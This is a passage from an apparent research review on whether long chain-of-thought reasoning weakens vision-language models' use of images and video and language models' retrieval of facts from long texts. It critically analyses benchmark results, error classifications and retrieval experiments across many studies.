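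An image can thus affect the model's choice of words without consistently making the words in the chain more likely. Suppose a model has written that the banana on the left is yellow. If the picture is scrambled, "left" becomes less likely, because only the picture showed where the banana was. "Yellow" may stay just as likely or become more so, because bananas usually are yellow. These effects can cancel out when averaged. So the fall from 11.73% to 2.25% is good evidence that the images had a smaller effect on later words, but it doesn't show that the images had been keeping the earlier text accurate or that priors took over.

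Another experiment in the same appendix found that the influence on the answer did not fade. Jiang and colleagues built 192 pairs of pictures, each showing a part and a whole. They kept one picture identical, changed its relation to the other, and measured how far the model's probabilities for the possible answers moved. The probabilities moved about as much late in the reasoning as early on, with a difference of +0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% interval −0.006 to 0.014). The task is narrow, and some of the influence may have passed through the written reasoning. But the result suggests that images can lose most of their effect on the typical next word and still affect the answer as much as before.

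The model also still responded to new image material late in its reasoning. Jiang and colleagues found that inserting the relevant part of the picture late raised the log probability of the right answer on V\*Bench by 0.18 more than inserting it early. A randomly chosen wrong part of the picture did about as well, so the gain may not have come from what the insert showed. On CV-Bench-3D, a set of questions about spatial layout, the advantage of inserting late was smaller, at 0.07, but the right scene did clearly better than a similar wrong one.

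### Taking the image away

Sun and colleagues tested whether a model could finish its reasoning without the image. They took questions from MathVista, dropped the 30.9% that QVQ-72B-Preview could answer without the image, and let the model reason normally about the rest. They then kept the first part of each response, deleted the image and everything the model had stored while reading and writing, and let the model complete the answer from the text alone. They did this at eight cutoff points, from the start of the response to seven-eighths of the way through.

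With the image present throughout, the model scored 43.1%. When they removed it at the halfway point, the score was 40.9%, a loss of only 2.2 points. Removing it early could cost about 20 points. Sun and colleagues describe the pattern as a near-exponential decline,

$$\Delta_{\text{visual}}(k) \propto e^{-k},$$

where $\Delta_{\text{visual}}(k)$ is the loss from removing the image after $k$ eighths of the reasoning. The formula can't hold exactly. A loss of 2.2 points at $k = 4$ would imply a loss of about 120 points at $k = 0$, which is more than the model's whole score. It is better to read it as a statement that the loss shrinks quickly at first and then levels off.

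The small loss at the halfway point is also a net figure. Removing the image could have made 2.2% of the answers wrong and changed nothing else, or it could have made about 8% wrong and corrected about 6%. In the second case, the image would influence the later reasoning much more than the scores suggest.

Sun and colleagues conclude that the model relies too much on its own text in the second half of its reasoning. But by the halfway point, the model may have already copied the measurements it needs from a diagram, or even worked out the answer, which would explain the result equally well. The experiment shows that the model usually no longer needed the image, but it doesn't show that the model would ignore the image if its own text were wrong.

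To test that, researchers would have to put a mistake in the notes and leave the image in place. Lyu and colleagues came close to this by planting false sentences, which the models they tested often accepted.

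## Does longer reasoning cause more mistakes about images?

Reasoning before answering often makes small open models less accurate on questions that mainly require looking at a picture, though it usually improves their accuracy on mathematics and science questions. The few strong commercial models with published comparisons do better with reasoning on most questions of both kinds. Most of these experiments only compare answers given with and without reasoning. Few vary the length of the reasoning, and two of those found that accuracy rises at first as reasoning gets longer, then levels off or falls.

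### Training models to reason

Liu and colleagues compared eight reasoning models with their Qwen2.5-VL base models on five sets of questions about what pictures show. Every reasoning model did worse overall than its base model, at both 3 and 7 billion parameters.

The type of training also mattered. Some developers use only reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and earns a reward for correct answers. Others add an earlier stage, supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates written examples of reasoning. On four of the question sets, the base model did best, models with only reinforcement learning came next, and models with both stages did worst. Liu and colleagues suggest that imitation teaches a model rigid, redundant reasoning. In one of their examples, OpenVLThinker, which had both stages, reasoned at length about a photograph of a shoe and wrongly concluded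 that someone had already tied it. Ocean-R1, which had only reinforcement learning, wrote less and avoided the mistake.

Differences in response length could explain this ordering. A later test of six 7-billion-parameter models included perception questions. On these, the two models trained in both stages averaged 163 and 188 tokens and scored 56% and 59%. The four trained only with reinforcement learning averaged 90 to 140 tokens and scored 60% to 63%. But the developers also used different training data, and of the two models trained in both stages, the one that wrote more scored higher.

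Steering a single model toward longer or shorter reasoning avoids this problem, though it has others. Across five models and six benchmarks, accuracy generally rose with length and then fell. It peaked at shorter lengths on questions about what a picture shows than on MathVista's math problems. Liu and colleagues also had the models answer after an empty chain of thought, and accuracy dropped on both kinds of question. Some of that drop may come from the unfamiliar format, but the result is still evidence against the idea that every added token of reasoning makes these models worse at perceiving images.

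To summarize the trade-off, Liu and colleagues built RH-Bench, a set of 500 reasoning questions and 500 perception questions, and a score called RH-AUC. For each reasoning length $T$, they measure accuracy on the reasoning questions, $R_T$, and on the perception questions, $H_T$. They rescale both so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, sort the lengths by $R_T$, and compute the area under the resulting curve:

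$$\text{RH-AUC} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{n-1} (r_k - r_{k-1})(h_k + h_{k-1}).$$

Here $n$ is the number of lengths, and $r_k$ and $h_k$ are the rescaled reasoning and perception accuracies at position $k$ after sorting, counting from 0. Suppose three lengths give the rescaled (reasoning, perception) pairs (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0). The area is 0.54 + 0.16 = 0.70, compared with 0.5 if perception had fallen in a straight line as reasoning improved.

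Ocean-R1-7B used fewer tokens than R1-OneVision-7B and scored higher on perception questions, reasoning questions and RH-AUC. It got 62.3% of the perception questions right with an average of 90 tokens, and 51.8% of the reasoning questions right with 262. R1-OneVision-7B got 55.7% of the perception questions right with 163 tokens, and 44.2% of the reasoning questions right with 457. The RH-AUC was 0.63 for Ocean-R1-7B and 0.46 for R1-OneVision-7B.

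However, RH-AUC is hard to interpret without the accuracy figures. ThinkLite-VL-7B had the highest perception accuracy of the nine models tested, 63.3%, but an RH-AUC of only 0.52. If Liu and colleagues rescaled each model separately, as the definition seems to imply, the score also doesn't reflect the size of any loss. A model whose perception accuracy falls from 62% to 61% could then get the same RH-AUC as one that falls from 62% to 40%.

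### Stopping the reasoning early

Tian and colleagues tracked accuracy during reasoning by having three reasoning models, R1-OneVision, VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1, answer before they had finished. On all four benchmarks, accuracy rose early in the reasoning and later leveled off or declined. The decline was clearest on MMStar and HallusionBench, which depend heavily on visual detail. Accuracy on both ended more than 2 points below its peak.

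That drop canceled most of what the models had gained from reasoning, so they did about as well as if they had answered at once, but worse than if they had stopped at the best point. The drop may be slightly overstated, because the highest of several noisy measurements is usually high partly by luck.

Tian and colleagues then had GPT-5 sort Vision-R1's wrong answers by cause. It attributed 55.23% to perception, such as misreading a chart, 33.05% to logic, and the rest to gaps in knowledge. They report that stopping the reasoning earlier could have avoided 32.35% of the perceptual errors.

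This figure is generous because it counts any correct answer along the way, even a lucky guess. Suppose Vision-R1 answers 1,000 questions and gets 400 wrong. About 221 of the errors would be perceptual, and about 71 of those, or 7% of all questions, would be recoverable. Yet average accuracy fell only a little more than 2 points from its peak, even on the benchmarks where the fall was clearest. No single stopping point would recover all 71 answers, because the model reached them at different points in its reasoning. Stopping early would also lose answers that the model gets right only later.

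It is also unclear what the 32.35% is a share of. According to the paper's introduction, a shorter reasoning chain could fix most of the perceptual errors. That would fit if 32.35% is a share of all errors, since it would then be 59% of the perceptual ones.

### Gains and losses by task

Whether reasoning helps depends heavily on the task. Jin and colleagues tested 14 models on the same questions with two prompts, one for a direct answer and one for step-by-step thinking before the answer. None of the models were trained as reasoning models. The table shows the average change in accuracy for the tasks with the clearest results.

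| Task | Change with reasoning (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Marking where a described object is | −4.6 |
| Questions that also need outside knowledge | −3.3 |
| Counting objects | −4.8 |
| Mathematics | +6.1 |
| Science | +2.9 |
| Comparing several images | +4.9 |

On logic and algorithm puzzles, larger models tended to gain from reasoning, while smaller ones gained little or lost accuracy.

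Only some of the losses come from misreading the picture. In one counting example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B did misread the scene, listing seven objects when there were nine and answering seven. But when Jin and colleagues asked InternVL3-38B to draw a box around a pink shirt, its reasoning focused on the person wearing the shirt, and it concluded that the box should run from the top of the head to the bottom of the pants. It may have identified the shirt correctly, then reasoned its way to locating something else. Questions that need outside knowledge, such as naming a famous player of the sport in a picture, are also weak evidence about perception, since a model can identify the sport correctly and still name the wrong person.

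Reasoning mostly helps with the steps that come after reading the picture. In one geometry problem, four angles of $x/6$, $x/4$, $x/3$ and $x/2$ make a straight line. Qwen2.5-VL-72B chose 168 when it answered directly, but when it reasoned, it wrote out the sum and got the correct answer, 144. When given several images, models tended to describe each one in words and then compare the descriptions. Relying on their own text helped here, as long as the descriptions included the relevant details.

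Jin and colleagues used only 200 questions for most of these tasks and 300 for locating objects, so another sample could change the smaller differences noticeably. But *ViThinker* (2026) reports a similar loss on benchmarks centered on visual detail, where reasoning in text alone scored 3.2% below the standard Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

### Video

Luo and colleagues made the same comparison on ten video benchmarks. The table gives the average change across all ten and the results on three of them. Video-MME is a general test, VideoMMMU tests learning from instructional videos, and VSI-Bench tests spatial reasoning.

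| Model | Benchmarks on which reasoning lowered the score | Average change (points) | Video-MME, direct → reasoning | VideoMMMU, direct → reasoning | VSI-Bench, direct → reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9 of 10 | −4.2 | 55.9 → 53.2 | 41.7 → 33.8 | 30.1 → 25.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8 of 10 | −2.4 | 59.2 → 54.7 | 47.3 → 47.8 | 32.3 → 31.4 |
| GPT-4o | 3 of 10 | +3.8 | 68.7 → 67.0 | 56.7 → 65.0 | 27.8 → 45.3 |

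GPT-4o, a commercial model from 2024, gained on seven benchmarks and lost less than 2 points on each of the others. VSI-Bench accounts for much of its average gain, but the average gain without it would still be about 2.3 points. The smaller Qwen model lost more than the larger one, which also suggests that stronger models lose less.

Luo and colleagues then looked at 20 question types in one benchmark. Reasoning made models worse at quick judgments, such as whether the scene changes, and better at counting movements or actions. This differs from Jin and colleagues' result for counting objects in still pictures. Perhaps a written tally is more useful when events happen one after another than when everything is visible at once.

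Some of the loss on video came from random errors rather than a consistent pull toward one wrong answer. When Luo and colleagues sampled 20 reasoning chains for each question and took the most common answer, accuracy improved significantly. Voting removes errors that occur in a minority of chains, but not errors that most chains share.

Luo and colleagues also give a simple argument for why longer chains might contain more mistakes. If each step goes wrong with a small probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the others, the chance that a chain of $T$ steps contains no error is

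$$(1-\varepsilon)^T \approx 1 - T\varepsilon.$$

The approximation holds only while $T\varepsilon$ is small. A constant error rate is enough to make longer chains go wrong more often, so the argument works even if the video doesn't lose influence as the reasoning goes on.

In *Journey Before Destination*, Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) had Claude 4 Sonnet check each sentence in which a reasoning model described an image. For ThinkLite-VL, a 7-billion-parameter model, Claude judged 8.4% of these sentences wrong on MMVP, a set of perception questions. If errors were independent, a reasoning chain with five such sentences would have a 36% chance of containing at least one error, and a chain with twenty would have an 83% chance.

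A model can misdescribe an image and still answer correctly, because the detail may be irrelevant or the model may correct it later. Uppaal and colleagues also used a second model to find wrong descriptions, and then had ThinkLite-VL rewrite them. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the checker, the error rate fell from 8.4% to 1.7%, and final accuracy rose from 35.0% to 39.7%. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B as the checker, the error rate fell to 2.1%, but final accuracy dropped to 32.0%. Final accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how often a model misdescribes an image while reasoning. The error rates are also uncertain, because they rely on Claude 4 Sonnet's ratings, which correlated only moderately (0.69) with those of human annotators.

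### Was the image misread from the start?

Some mistakes blamed on longer reasoning may happen when the model first looks at the image. Diao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Overthinking in Large Vision-Language Models via Gated Perception-Reasoning Optimization*, argue that models often misinterpret important details "before reasoning begins" and that further reasoning is unlikely to correct these errors. They ran Qwen2.5-VL on about 790,000 questions and had a GPT model classify its errors. Perception errors were more than twice as common as reasoning errors.

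One of Luo and colleagues' examples fits this account. In a short video, a hand bends a flat piece of paper. Both Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Video-R1-7B began by describing the paper as already bent, and so concluded that the hand was straightening it. Video-R1 made the error about the paper's shape in its first sentence. It later wrote "Wait" and considered the other option, but returned to the same wrong answer.

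But we can't tell much about when perceptual errors occur from how common they are. Diao and colleagues' classifier judged each error from the question, the image, the model's answer and the correct answer, and this information can't establish whether the model misread the image at the start or later. Tian and colleagues also found that perceptual errors were the largest group, and took this as support for visual forgetting.

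The proportions also depend on how researchers define the categories. Jin and colleagues separated misreading a picture from reasoning badly about a picture the model had read correctly, and they put more than 80% of the failures on logic puzzles in the second category. A scheme that counts every mistake involving the image as perceptual would classify the same failures very differently.

The early answers in Tian and colleagues' study are better evidence about when the mistakes begin. If stopping earlier could recover 32% of Vision-R1's perceptual errors, then the model never gave the right answer at any tested point in the other 68%. If the recoverable share was really 59%, it was still never right in 41%. Because the measure overcounts recoverable errors, the true share in which the model never knew the answer is probably higher. Misreading the image from the start explains these cases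 better than forgetting it later. In the recoverable cases, the model may have lost a correct reading, or it may have guessed correctly for a while.

The two accounts are also compatible. *ThinkWise* (2026) suggests that longer chains "may reinforce unreliable perceptual premises", so a model that misreads an image early may become less likely to correct the mistake as it reasons further. This is a plausible explanation for the bent paper. To test it, researchers would need to compare how often models correct the same early misreading in short and long chains.

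*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) found that reasoning can help with one question about a picture and leave a closely related one unsolved. Twelve open-weight models saw two views of an object made of 10 to 15 colored blocks. Turning on thinking mode raised their accuracy by 13.9 points at counting the different colors but lowered it at counting all the blocks. Accuracy at counting the blocks of each color rose only from 0.7% to 1.0%, while people scored 93.3%. The models often failed to correct visual misreadings as they reasoned, and larger token budgets lowered accuracy at counting all the blocks and at matching an object to its flat outlines. Thinking mode also came with instructions for breaking each task into steps, which may explain some of its effects.

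Models can make these misreadings even when the image features contain the right information. In Qwen3.5-27B, a small network trained on the image features entering the language model got all the color counts right for 65% of objects, compared with 3% for the model itself. The network had the advantage of training on 800 similar objects, but its success shows that the counts were available to the language model. At least in this case, the model misperceived the image early on because it failed to use what the image encoder provided, so looking again could in principle help.

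### Do stronger models have the same problem?

Nearly all the evidence that reasoning harms perception comes from open models, many of them small and built on Qwen2.5-VL. None of the studies above varied the length of reasoning in a current frontier model. The closest test is in *Can LVLMs Uncover the Truth Behind Visual Illusions?* (Zhao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). It uses 650 real photographs that mislead the eye, such as a van with a gray convertible painted on its side, and more than 3,000 questions about them. The table shows each model's accuracy with thinking mode off and on. Detection questions ask whether something is present or has some property, and description questions are open-ended.

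| Model | Detection, off → on | Description, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 64.5% → 68.2% | 51.5% → 54.3% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 65.3% → 67.8% | 54.9% → 56.3% |
| Seed-2.0 | 58.5% → 62.9% | 56.7% → 59.3% |
| GLM-4.6V (106B) | 47.6% → 52.5% | 43.9% → 47.7% |
| Qwen3.5 (397B) | 68.0% → 64.7% | 45.5% → 48.0% |
| Qwen3.6 (35B) | 62.8% → 59.2% | 43.6% → 45.9% |
| Qwen3.6 (27B) | 62.1% → 60.9% | 44.4% → 46.2% |

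The three commercial models, at the top of the table, improved on both kinds of question. Only the Qwen models got worse at detection, though they also improved at description. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since Qwen3.5 is by far the largest open model in the table. How its developers trained it may matter more, which is a reason to be cautious about a literature that relies so heavily on one family of models.

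The split between commercial and open models was clearer when Zhao and colleagues asked the models to choose the causes of an illusion from a list. Thinking raised the scores of all three commercial models by 3 to 7 points and lowered the scores of all four open models by 2 to 6 points. Zhao and colleagues conclude from this task that models do better without thinking, but their figures support that only for the open models.

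Reasoning may help more with illusions than with most images, because illusions are designed to make the first impression wrong and a second look often corrects it. The experiment also only compared thinking on with thinking off, so GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro might still lose accuracy if they reasoned for much longer. Newer models have since overtaken both. The 3D study tested four commercial models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro, but only with thinking on, so it can't show whether reasoning helped them.

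Small models can also benefit from reasoning when it stays tied to the picture. In *Thinking with Visual Grounding*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained the 4-billion-parameter Gemma3 to mark the location of each object it mentioned while reasoning. On two counting benchmarks and four spatial ones, the trained model did better than both the original model and a version that reasoned only in words.

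## Can a model still retrieve a fact from a long text after it has reasoned?

A long text allows a stricter test than a picture, because a question about it can have one exact answer that appears in one place. Small open models are much worse at finding such an answer when they first have to work out what to look for. But several larger and newer models do better on long texts with reasoning than without it, so this doesn't seem to be a general effect of reasoning.

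### Looking up a value after a math problem

In *RecaLLM*, Whitecross and Rahimi (2026) built two tasks around a long table that pairs numbered keys with random strings of characters. In the direct task, the model gets a key and has to find the matching string. In the other task, it gets a math problem whose solution is the key, so it has to calculate before it can look up the string. They added irrelevant entries to the table to produce inputs of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens.

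In one example, Qwen3-8B, in thinking mode, had to solve x = 64 + 64 × 44 and look up the value for key x in a table of more than 200 rows. It correctly calculated x = 2,880. It then listed over 250 keys and wrote that it saw key 2880, but gave the value as "aNdVypRo8F" instead of the correct string, which began "oWIO".

The table shows the accuracy of five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, one of them in two modes. The last two columns come from a follow-up test in which the researchers supplied the correct key and the start of its entry.

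| Model | Direct, 4K–32K | Direct, 64K–128K | After math, 4K–32K | After math, 64K–128K | Entry started, 4K–32K | Entry started, 64K–128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 80.6% | 25.5% | 27.1% | 2.2% | 40.7% | 7.9% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 61.1% | 15.8% | 32.0% | 2.0% | 32.8% | 5.7% |
| ProLong-8B-512K | 79.5% | 30.3% | 7.7% | 0.0% | 22.2% | 9.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 67.1% | 33.8% | 33.0% | 11.9% | 37.7% | 16.5% |
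| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 82.2% | 43.2% | 47.6% | 8.8% | 53.2% | 16.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 72.9% | 37.0% | 53.4% | 14.9% | 52.5% | 17.9% |

Every model did worse after the math problem, an effect that Whitecross and Rahimi call "lost in thought". Math accuracy stayed high at all lengths, so wrong keys explain little of the loss. Priors don't explain it either, because the values are random strings. A model can therefore lose access to a supplied fact even when no prior favors a different answer.

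Dilution can't explain much of the loss. On the shorter inputs, Qwen3-8B with thinking off wrote an average of only 236 more tokens than in the direct task. This lengthened the context by about 6% at most, yet accuracy fell from 82.2% to 47.6%. The experiment is weak evidence about reasoning length, though, because Whitecross and Rahimi compared lookups with and without a calculation but did not vary the calculation's length.

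Turning thinking on also had mixed effects on Qwen3-8B. On the shorter inputs, it lowered accuracy on direct lookups by 9 points but raised accuracy after a math problem by 6 points.

R1-Distill-Llama-8B is a poor test of the effect. It wrote about 2,000 fewer tokens with the math problem than in the direct task, so its accuracy fell while its output got shorter. It also tried to look up the value in only 41% of the shorter examples where it had solved the problem, so much of its drop in accuracy may come from not attempting the lookup.

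Whether the effect grows with input length depends on the measure. As a share of direct accuracy, Llama's loss rose from 66% on the shorter inputs to 91% on the longer ones. In percentage points, it fell from 53.5 to 23.3, because even the direct lookups mostly failed on the longer inputs.

The two tasks also differ in when the key becomes available. If the prompt states the key before the table, the model can identify the right row as it reads. When the model has to solve a math problem to get the key, it has the key only after reading every row. Whitecross and Rahimi put the question before the table in some prompts and after it in others, and the published averages combine the two. Comparing only the prompts that ended with the question would show how much of the gap remains when neither task provides the key before the table.

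### Failed copying or failed search?

After the math problem, a model could fail to retrieve the value because it forgets the key, or because it doesn't match its own phrase "the row for 2880" to the row's form in the table. The follow-up test removes both difficulties. For each model and input length, Whitecross and Rahimi took 200 examples in which the model had solved the problem, and cut off its text where it first tried to look up the value. They then restated the key, added the start of the entry exactly as it appears in the table, and let the model continue.

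In the example above, the inserted text ended with "2880," and the model only had to copy the string that follows those characters in the table, but it wrote "aNdVypRo8F" again. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct completed 40.7% of the entries correctly on the shorter inputs, about half its accuracy on direct lookups. The rise from 27.1% may overstate the benefit of the inserted text, because this test left out the examples with a wrong key.

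Whitecross and Rahimi conclude that the main problem is copying, since the model already has the right key to look for. They suggest that related text written during the reasoning interferes with the copying. Having the right key rules out a search for the wrong one, but it doesn't fully separate copying from search. To continue "2880," correctly, the model still has to attend to the one place in the table where those characters occur, among hundreds of similar rows.

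The wrong answers could help settle this. If a wrong value belongs to another row, the model copied accurately from the wrong place, and if it appears nowhere in the table, the model made it up. Whitecross and Rahimi describe the wrong values as hallucinated, but they don't report how many appear in other rows.

### What DeepSeek-R1 remembers

A much larger reasoning model did well on an easier test. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes 100 inputs of 120,000 tokens, each with an invented fact about the user hidden among unrelated documents. One fact was that the user thinks the snooze button was invented to test human willpower. DeepSeek-R1 found the fact 95% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was not a reasoning model, found it every time.

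Here the question specifies what to look for, and the hidden sentence stands out from the surrounding text. In the snooze-button example, DeepSeek-R1 quoted the sentence near the start of its reasoning and could then work from that nearby copy. The lookup after a math problem is harder because the model has to calculate before it can identify which entry to quote.

Some of DeepSeek-R1's failures had little to do with retrieval. For example, when asked what affects the user's mood, it broke off mid-sentence, began explaining a programming technique in Chinese, and never finished its reasoning.

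*Thoughtology* also tested whether the model could recall something from its own reasoning. The prompt told DeepSeek-R1 to choose a historical fact, solve ten competition math problems and then restate the fact. In 30% of 50 attempts, it didn't state a fact at the start. In the other attempts, about 35, it recalled the fact nearly 85% of the time. The model could therefore usually recall a fact after a lot of unrelated work, although the sample was small and some failures were again incoherent text. The test didn't include a comparison in which the model restated the fact immediately, so it isn't clear how many of the failures were caused by the math problems.

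### Long inputs lower accuracy even when retrieval succeeds

Long inputs can also make a model worse at using facts it can retrieve. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) took short problems and inserted up to 30,000 tokens of essays between the information and the question. In a separate run, they asked the models to recite the problem word for word. With 30,000 tokens inserted, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, but its accuracy at answering them was 24.2% lower than on the short versions.

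Du and colleagues replaced the essays with blank spaces to see whether their content had distracted the models, but accuracy still fell. They then blocked the two open models, Llama and Mistral, from attending to the filler, so that only the distance between the information and the question had changed. At 30,000 tokens, Llama's accuracy on a programming test dropped from 57.3% to 7.3%. Accuracy also fell when the filler came first and the information stood right before the question, so distance isn't the only cause.

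The models that Du and colleagues tested could recite the evidence but often failed to solve the problem, which is nearly the reverse of being lost in thought. In the lookup test, models solved the problem but often failed to recite the value. Input length also can't explain the gap between the two lookup tasks, because Whitecross and Rahimi compared them at the same input lengths.

Input length may still matter for long reasoning, because reasoning also puts text between the evidence and the answer. With 3,750 blocked tokens, about the length of a fairly long chain of thought, the two open models lost 1.7 to 11.3 points, depending on the task. But unlike blank filler, reasoning can restate the evidence close to the answer. Du and colleagues had a model recite the relevant information and then solve the problem in a new prompt without the long text. This raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5%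 to 66.7% on math problems with about 26,000 tokens of essays.

The commercial models in the study mostly lost less accuracy than the others. With blank filler added, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still got every question right on a simple task of adding up variables. One exception was a Claude model, which lost 67.6 points on the multiple-choice problems. All of these models are now old.

### Long inputs also shorten the reasoning

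Irrelevant text can also make a model reason less. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave five models the same olympiad math problems both alone and after a long passage from Shakespeare's plays.

| Model | Reasoning tokens, alone → after Shakespeare | Change in tokens | Accuracy, alone → after Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28,771 → 16,415 | −43% | 74.5% → 67.8% |
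| Gemma 4 31B | 9,240 → 6,252 | −32% | 72.7% → 67.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 24,180 → 11,876 | −51% | 73.8% → 64.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 23,090 → 19,879 | −14% | 82.8% → 80.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 29,615 → 23,380 | −21% | 74.8% → 70.8% |

The largest cut in reasoning, 74%, came from a different setup, in which Gemini 3 Flash answered a science question after an unrelated earlier exchange. Its accuracy fell only from 89.6% to 88.7%, so some of the missing reasoning was probably unnecessary.

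The extra text mostly shortened the part of the reasoning where the model checks its answer. When Qwen3-32B worked on easier math problems, the Shakespeare passage shortened its reasoning before the first proposed answer by 12% and its reasoning afterward by 36%. Rodionov and colleagues also took nearly finished reasoning chains, removed the last 64 tokens and let the model write 64 new ones. The model finished its reasoning within those tokens 21% of the time without the extra text in the prompt and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of it. With the extra text, it also wrote "Wait" less than half as often. Since the chains were identical, the difference must come from the prompt.

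This complicates any test that makes a document longer and then measures accuracy. A model may reason too little when the document is longer, which is a different problem from reasoning that drifts from the evidence. To separate these problems, researchers would have to vary document length and reasoning length independently.

Rodionov and colleagues came close to this when they appended "Wait, let's check everything again" to the shortened reasoning chains. With the Shakespeare passage still in place, Gemma 4 31B's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3%. With the passage removed, it rose to 71.8%, close to the 72.7% it scored on the problems alone. Too little checking explains part of the loss, but the irrelevant text also made the checks less effective. The math problems didn't depend on the long text, so the result doesn't show whether more reasoning would weaken a model's use of a document.

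### Copying too much of the input

Models can also copy far too much of a long text into their reasoning. *RULER* (2024), a set of artificial tests on long texts, listed simply copying from the context and falling back on knowledge from training among the common failures. *Copy Less, Ground More* (Fang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured copying in seven reasoning models, using arithmetic word problems whose facts were scattered among irrelevant numerical descriptions.

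Their measure is the share of all runs of $n$ consecutive tokens in the reasoning that also appear in the prompt:

$$\text{Overlap}_n = \frac{1}{m-n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{m-n+1}\mathbf{1}\left[(y_i,\ldots,y_{i+n-1}) \in \mathcal{N}_n(x)\right].$$

Here $y$ is the reasoning, $m$ is its length in tokens, and $\mathcal{N}_n(x)$ is the set of all runs of $n$ tokens in the prompt $x$. With runs of three tokens and prompts of 8,000 tokens, overlap ranged from 20.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 43.7% for Qwen3.5-9B. At 64,000 tokens, overlap was higher for every model, reaching 29.7% for Claude and 70.8% for Qwen-3.5-Plus. Part of this rise is due to chance, because a longer prompt contains more short phrases that the reasoning could match. Matches of ten tokens are much less likely to occur by chance, and they made up 52.7% of Qwen3.5-9B's reasoning at 64,000 tokens.

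In an extreme case, a model had to name the three most frequent words in a long list of nonsense words. It began copying the list and used its whole budget of 16,384 tokens without answering. The overlap was 97.6%.

Answers were more often wrong when the reasoning copied heavily. With 64,000-token prompts, DeepSeek-V3.2 got 55% to 64% of the problems right when fewer than 40% of the ten-token runs were copied. Above that level, accuracy fell to 11% and then to zero, while the average reasoning length rose from about 21,000 tokens to more than 58,000. The pattern also held among problems that needed the same number of steps, so difficulty doesn't fully explain it. But a model that can't find the relevant facts may copy more because it is already failing. For two of the smaller models, most of the reasoning chains with the heaviest copying also ran out of tokens, which would make them wrong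 whatever they had copied.

Six of the seven models copied more selectively when they answered correctly. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, copied more of the relevant facts and less of the rest. The exception was Claude, which copied little whether its answer was right or wrong.

This failure is a loss of grounding, but the reasoning chain still depends heavily on the prompt because most of it is copied text. Replacing the whole prompt in an evidence-swap test would strongly affect the chain, even though the model was making poor use of the facts that determine the answer.

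### When reasoning helps with long texts

Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, found large gains from reasoning when models had to collect several facts. They scattered up to 20 short records through passages of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens and asked the models how many there were. Across 12 comparisons, most between two modes of the same model, reasoning raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points. Without reasoning, median accuracy on the shortest passages was 100% for three records, 30% for ten and zero for twenty.

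Shan and colleagues traced attention in two models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, on inputs of about 10,000 tokens, and the patterns suggest why. When a model answered at once, it spread its attention over all the records and had to combine them in a single step. When it reasoned first, it listed the records one by one, and just before each new item, some of its attention heads focused on the next record in the passage. These models could therefore still retrieve material from the input well into their reasoning.

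Each retrieval can still fail, and small risks add up over many steps here too. If 2% of retrievals failed independently, a model would find all the records 90% of the time when there were five and 67% when there were twenty. In the experiments, answers given after thinking also became less accurate when a long passage contained many records.

Qwen3-8B did badly in the lookup test and well in the counting test. In the counting test, it is clear from the start what to look for, and the records look different from the surrounding text. In the lookup test, the target is one of hundreds of rows in the same format, and the model must first calculate which row to find. Reasoning seems to help when it consists of going through the text, but the lookup test shows that it can hurt when a model has to return to the text after doing something else.

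Results from a test on long illustrated documents fit this account. *An Empirical Study of VLM Pipelines for Long-Document QA* (2026) reports that reasoning raised accuracy by about 4 to 6 points in five of six configurations, with no clear change in the sixth. Reasoning helped Qwen3.5-9B more when the model had more pages to search, raising accuracy by 6.4 points when it was given every page and by 2.0 points when a search step had already picked out the relevant ones.

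Reasoning has less room to improve simpler retrieval and can make it slightly worse. In the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), turning on thinking lowered the average *RULER* scores of four models with 4 to 32 billion parameters by 1.7 to 4.7 points. The report suggests that thinking may interfere with retrieval, but the test capped thinking at 8,192 tokens, so some of the loss could come from reasoning that was cut short. Larger reasoning models can do well on *RULER*. In *LoongRL* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 averaged 95.0, about the same as GPT-4o's 95.1, although it fell further behind at 128,000 tokens.

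The strongest evidence against a general loss of retrieval comes from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which compares three levels of reasoning in the same models on inputs of up to a million tokens. In the MRCR test, a model must reproduce a particular reply from a long conversation that contains several similar ones. Much like the lookup test, this requires exact copying after reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 44.7 without thinking, 83.3 at high effort and 83.5 at maximum effort. On CorpusQA, a set of questions about large collections of documents, it scored 35.6%, 56.5% and 62.0% at the same three levels. The smaller V4-Flash also gained on both tests at each step. If longer reasoning generally made exact retrieval harder, the MRCR score should have dropped at maximum effort, unless other benefits of the extra reasoning hid the loss.

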